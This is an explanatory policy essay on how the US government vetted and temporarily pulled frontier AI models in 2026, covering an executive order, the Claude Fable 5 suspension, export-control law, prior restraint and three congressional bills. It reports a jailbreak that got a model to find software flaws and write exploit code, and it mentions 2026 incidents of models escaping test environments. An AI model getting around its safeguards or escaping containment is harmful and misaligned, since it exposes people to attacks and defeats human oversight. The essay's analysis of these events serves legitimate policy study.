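A government can also use approval as leverage. Apple needed approval to offer AI features on iPhones in China and chose Alibaba as its partner. Nobody had suggested that the models had failed a test, but in June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC was holding up the companies' application because of the trade conflict with Washington.

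### A voluntary American review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could:

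- ask the government whether a model they were developing was covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early

News reports often misstated the 30-day period. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), described vetting for up to a month before models' "public release". The order counts the period back from when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". If a developer planned to give its partners a model on September 1 and release it to the public on October 1, the news reports' reading would have the government's access start on September 1 at the earliest. Under the order, access could start on August 2, a month before any outside partner had the model and two months before the public did.

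The difference matters most for a model that can find software flaws. Officials who get it before the partners do can secure government systems first and influence who gets it next. But "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government a single day would still comply with the framework.

The NSA's test measures only hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses.

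Section 3(c) of Trump's order states that nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government, so a developer that thought officials had treated it unfairly could not sue to enforce the framework.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners, for defensive work. The two shared an underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards.

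At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government letter citing national security authorities. The letter ordered it to stop any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic said it understood that the government had acted because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws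 and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The government's concern was reasonable in principle. Fable differed from Mythos only in its safeguards, so a general way around them would have given every customer one of the most capable hacking tools in existence. On June 12, officials did not know how broadly the jailbreak worked, and each day they waited could have given attackers another day to exploit it.

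Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and harmless. When it ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could write the demonstration exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. If that is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk, because anyone who lost access to Fable could do the same thing with a free Chinese model. Anthropic chose these tests and had a lot of money at stake, but its claim is specific enough for an outsider to check, and the government has published nothing to contradict it.

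The company also warned that requiring every developer to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments", because no developer has built a model that resists all jailbreaks.

The models came back in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American companies and federal agencies, more than 100 of them according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. A single filter aimed at the technique in the Amazon report ended the standoff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding requests more often.

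By Anthropic's account, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the directive is harder to justify, because the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place on June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's explanation was vaguer. Bove reports that he credited two weeks of work with the company to make sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

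The government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so it had the early access that many of the 2023 proposals recommended. It still pulled the model three days after release. More access would not have prevented this, because officials and developers had never agreed on how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act. Anthropic has since proposed a scale with four measures: how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first measure.

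A rule aimed at foreign attackers also hurt defenders. American organizations lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating to restore it to the wider group of Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Suppliers to foreign hospitals and banks could not use the model to find their own security flaws.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. It showed the model to the government beforehand and, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Altman calling the limited launch "bad news" and writing that it had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had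 cleared a broad launch.

The twelve-day delay was short compared with the seven months OpenAI had chosen to hold back GPT-4. More importantly, everyone involved, including reporters, now treated the government's approval as what decided the launch date. The government had not ordered OpenAI to do anything, but its action against a competitor two weeks earlier had shown what it could do.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the administration has not published it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question mattered because the US government had just spent several weeks asking American companies to hold new models back from British testers.

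Secrecy makes sense for the NSA's hacking test because developers could train a model to do badly on questions they had seen, and attackers could learn which skills officials feared most. There is much less reason to keep deadlines, eligibility rules or appeals secret. A startup planning its first frontier model needs to know how long the government may delay a release, and publishing that limit would not help hackers.

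### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, Trump also signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", without changing its legal definition.

The Accord resembles the promises companies made to the Biden White House in 2023, but the Trump administration has since added deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the administration said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

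Outside auditors could provide evidence from someone other than the company or the White House, which the June decisions lacked. But the companies have four weeks to hire auditors, and that deadline falls a month before the standards are due. A company choosing its auditor in December cannot know what the auditor will have to check, and the auditor cannot know whether it has the right staff. The Accord is also voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law.

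### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created a de facto licensing system. It concedes that no single step did this, but says the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it.

Its main worry is favoritism. If officials choose trusted partners in secret, it suggests, they could give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. They could also delay one company's model while clearing that of a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, and the center is a partisan opponent of Trump. But the first company the administration acted against was Anthropic, with which it had an unusually bad relationship. Earlier in the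 year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The center accepts that another administration might legitimately have restricted the same models, and it wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, with required disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic takes almost the same position. It said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

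Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, wants a more fundamental limit. Quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Ball argues that the most important legal questions in AI all concern the First Amendment. He asks which cases would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. If courts agreed with Ball, Congress would be limited too, and some of the safeguards that the Center for American Progress wants would not be enough to make a release rule constitutional.

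Defenders of the vetting can point out that both companies' models reached the public within three weeks of the government stepping in. Anthropic fixed a weakness, promised the government earlier access to future models and offered staff and computing power for joint research. The two months between Mythos Preview and the executive order were too short to pass a statute, and a formal agency might have taken longer than 18 days to reach any decision.

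The speed is an advantage, but officials could act quickly because they didn't have to give reasons. That also let them recall a model over behavior that, on the evidence published so far, a much weaker model could match. Officials who have to write down their reasons are more likely to notice this before they decide.

### Which law allows it?

An executive order can tell agencies how to use the powers Congress has given them, but it cannot create a new power over private companies, so Executive Order 14409 could only invite developers to take part. To stop Fable 5, the government had to rely on a statute, and it used export controls.

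The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule first. It can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This power over "deemed exports" probably explains why the June directive covered Anthropic's own employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of these controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

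Export controls are an awkward fit for a model that customers use remotely. A Fable customer in Paris received only the model's answers, while its parameters stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled. The Commerce Department had for years told cloud companies that letting a foreigner use software on their servers was generally not an export of that software. The government could reply that an answer containing a working exploit is itself controlled technology, but that argument would apply to only a small share of Fable's output.

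Export rules also generally exempt published information. A January 2025 Biden administration rule, which the Trump administration withdrew four months later, controlled the weights of the most advanced models but exempted weights that anyone could download. Export controls therefore work best on models that companies keep on their own servers, where they can most easily fix or withdraw them, and are weakest on open-weight models, which developers can't recall after release.

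A company has few ways to challenge an export decision in court, because the 2018 act exempts such decisions from most of the ordinary law on court review of agencies. It could still argue that the department had violated the Constitution or gone well beyond the statute. The Supreme Court has said since 2022 that an agency claiming a power of great economic and political importance needs clear authorization from Congress, and deciding when the public may use the leading AI models seems to be such a power. But judges usually defer to the president on national security, and Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court.

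### Prior restraint

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, orders that stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterward. A rule on releasing models can be a prior restraint only if a model counts as speech.

The closest precedent comes from the 1990s, when the government required a license to export strong encryption software. It applied this rule to Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no firm deadline or meaningful court review. The government's June 2026 scheme had the same faults. The 1999 ruling is not binding, however, because the full appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case,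 and the government loosened its rules before a final decision.

But model weights are less like speech than Bernstein's code was. The panel protected source code because programmers read it to learn one another's ideas, and nobody reads a trillion parameters that way. A developer's written description of its training method is much easier to defend as speech, and so is the text that a person writes with a model's help. Blocking a model for its hacking ability is also different from blocking it for the opinions in its output. In 2001 another appeals court held that a program for copying DVDs was partly speech but that Congress could still restrict what the program did.

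Because of that distinction, an American court would probably strike down a Chinese-style review. A rule that a chatbot must give acceptable answers about politics regulates ideas directly. The Center for American Progress fears that American officials might quietly ask for changes to a model's political answers before clearing its release, and the same objection would apply. Trump had already signed an order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing in 2025. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders have no good way to find out whether officials have made such a request.

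Even if a model is speech, the government can sometimes require approval before it is released. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set out the conditions. The censor must quickly either approve the film or go to court and prove that it is unprotected, and the court must rule promptly. A release law could copy this by giving the regulator, say, 30 days to clear a model or take its evidence to a judge, who would have another 14 days to decide. If the regulator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

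Such deadlines suit a quick hacking test better than a laboratory trial that takes weeks. A judge would therefore have to be willing to extend a block on release, even with only partial evidence, when the possible harm was grave enough. Courts have done this at least once, in 1979, when a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. An American order against a model could likewise become pointless once a Chinese developer released an equally capable one.

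GPT-5.6 raises a different legal problem, because OpenAI agreed to the delay. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors notices that called some titles objectionable and mentioned possible prosecution. The distributors stopped selling those titles. The commission claimed that it only gave advice, but the Supreme Court ruled against it and treated the notices as a form of censorship. A court could view a request to OpenAI the same way if officials had threatened the company with the treatment Anthropic got. There is no public evidence of such a threat, and OpenAI, the only party likely to have any, has little reason to sue the government that clears its models. Ball is therefore looking for plaintiffs outside the laboratories, such as customers who lost a tool they used to write or do research.

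### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | Government's power over release | Status |
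|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Revised House bill |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Must approve an advanced model before release | Senate bill, announced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards and can block release | Discussion draft |

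The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). As introduced, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting operations used in later modifications. Its strictest tiers depended on how much a developer and its affiliates had spent on AI development over three years (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

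The July bill would have let the government suspend a model's development or release. It would also have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, considered this a sensible compromise, because states would have kept most of their authority over how people use AI. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

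Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of these bills that would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. That would fix the lack of authority, since Congress would have granted the power openly. It would also make the prior restraint question unavoidable, because every advanced model would need approval, even those nobody suspected of being dangerous. The bill would be easier to defend if it gave the regulator a short deadline and a narrow list of dangers. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and wanted a law to require it of all of them.

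The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in that direction, although its monitors would work for the government. They would test models before internal use as well as before release, so they would also review a model like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people, as happened in the 2026 escapes from test environments. Representative Sara Jacobs mentioned those escapes when the sponsors published an outline in November. Her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties, "due process" and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

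The draft would also let CAISI require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. A rule that covered only release could not ban such research. This power would be the hardest to use well, because CAISI would have to measure how fast capabilities were growing inside a company. METR could do this only roughly in November, even with extensive access to Anthropic's data.

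All three bills would give the power to the department that sent the June directive, and the president can dismiss its secretary. A statute would require the secretary to follow public rules, but would not make the secretary independent. Courts would have to provide most of the protection against favoritism, so the wording on judicial review may matter more than whether a bill uses the word "license". Congress could also overcorrect by making the power too narrow. Hashim wrote in October that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would arguably have made dangerous releases legally harder to stop, because it replaced a vague but broad power with a narrow one.

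If this Congress does not pass the three bills before it ends on January 3, 2027, they will have to start again in the next one, where Democrats will have the majority. Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of them, and a Republican president would have to sign any bill that passes, or Congress would have to override a veto.

If the SAFE AI Act became law in early 2027, most of its measures would not apply until the second half of 2028, because the draft allows 18 months to prepare. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5 18 months before December 2026. But the secretary's emergency power would start almost immediately, so for more than a year the government could halt a model without having finished the standards for judging it.
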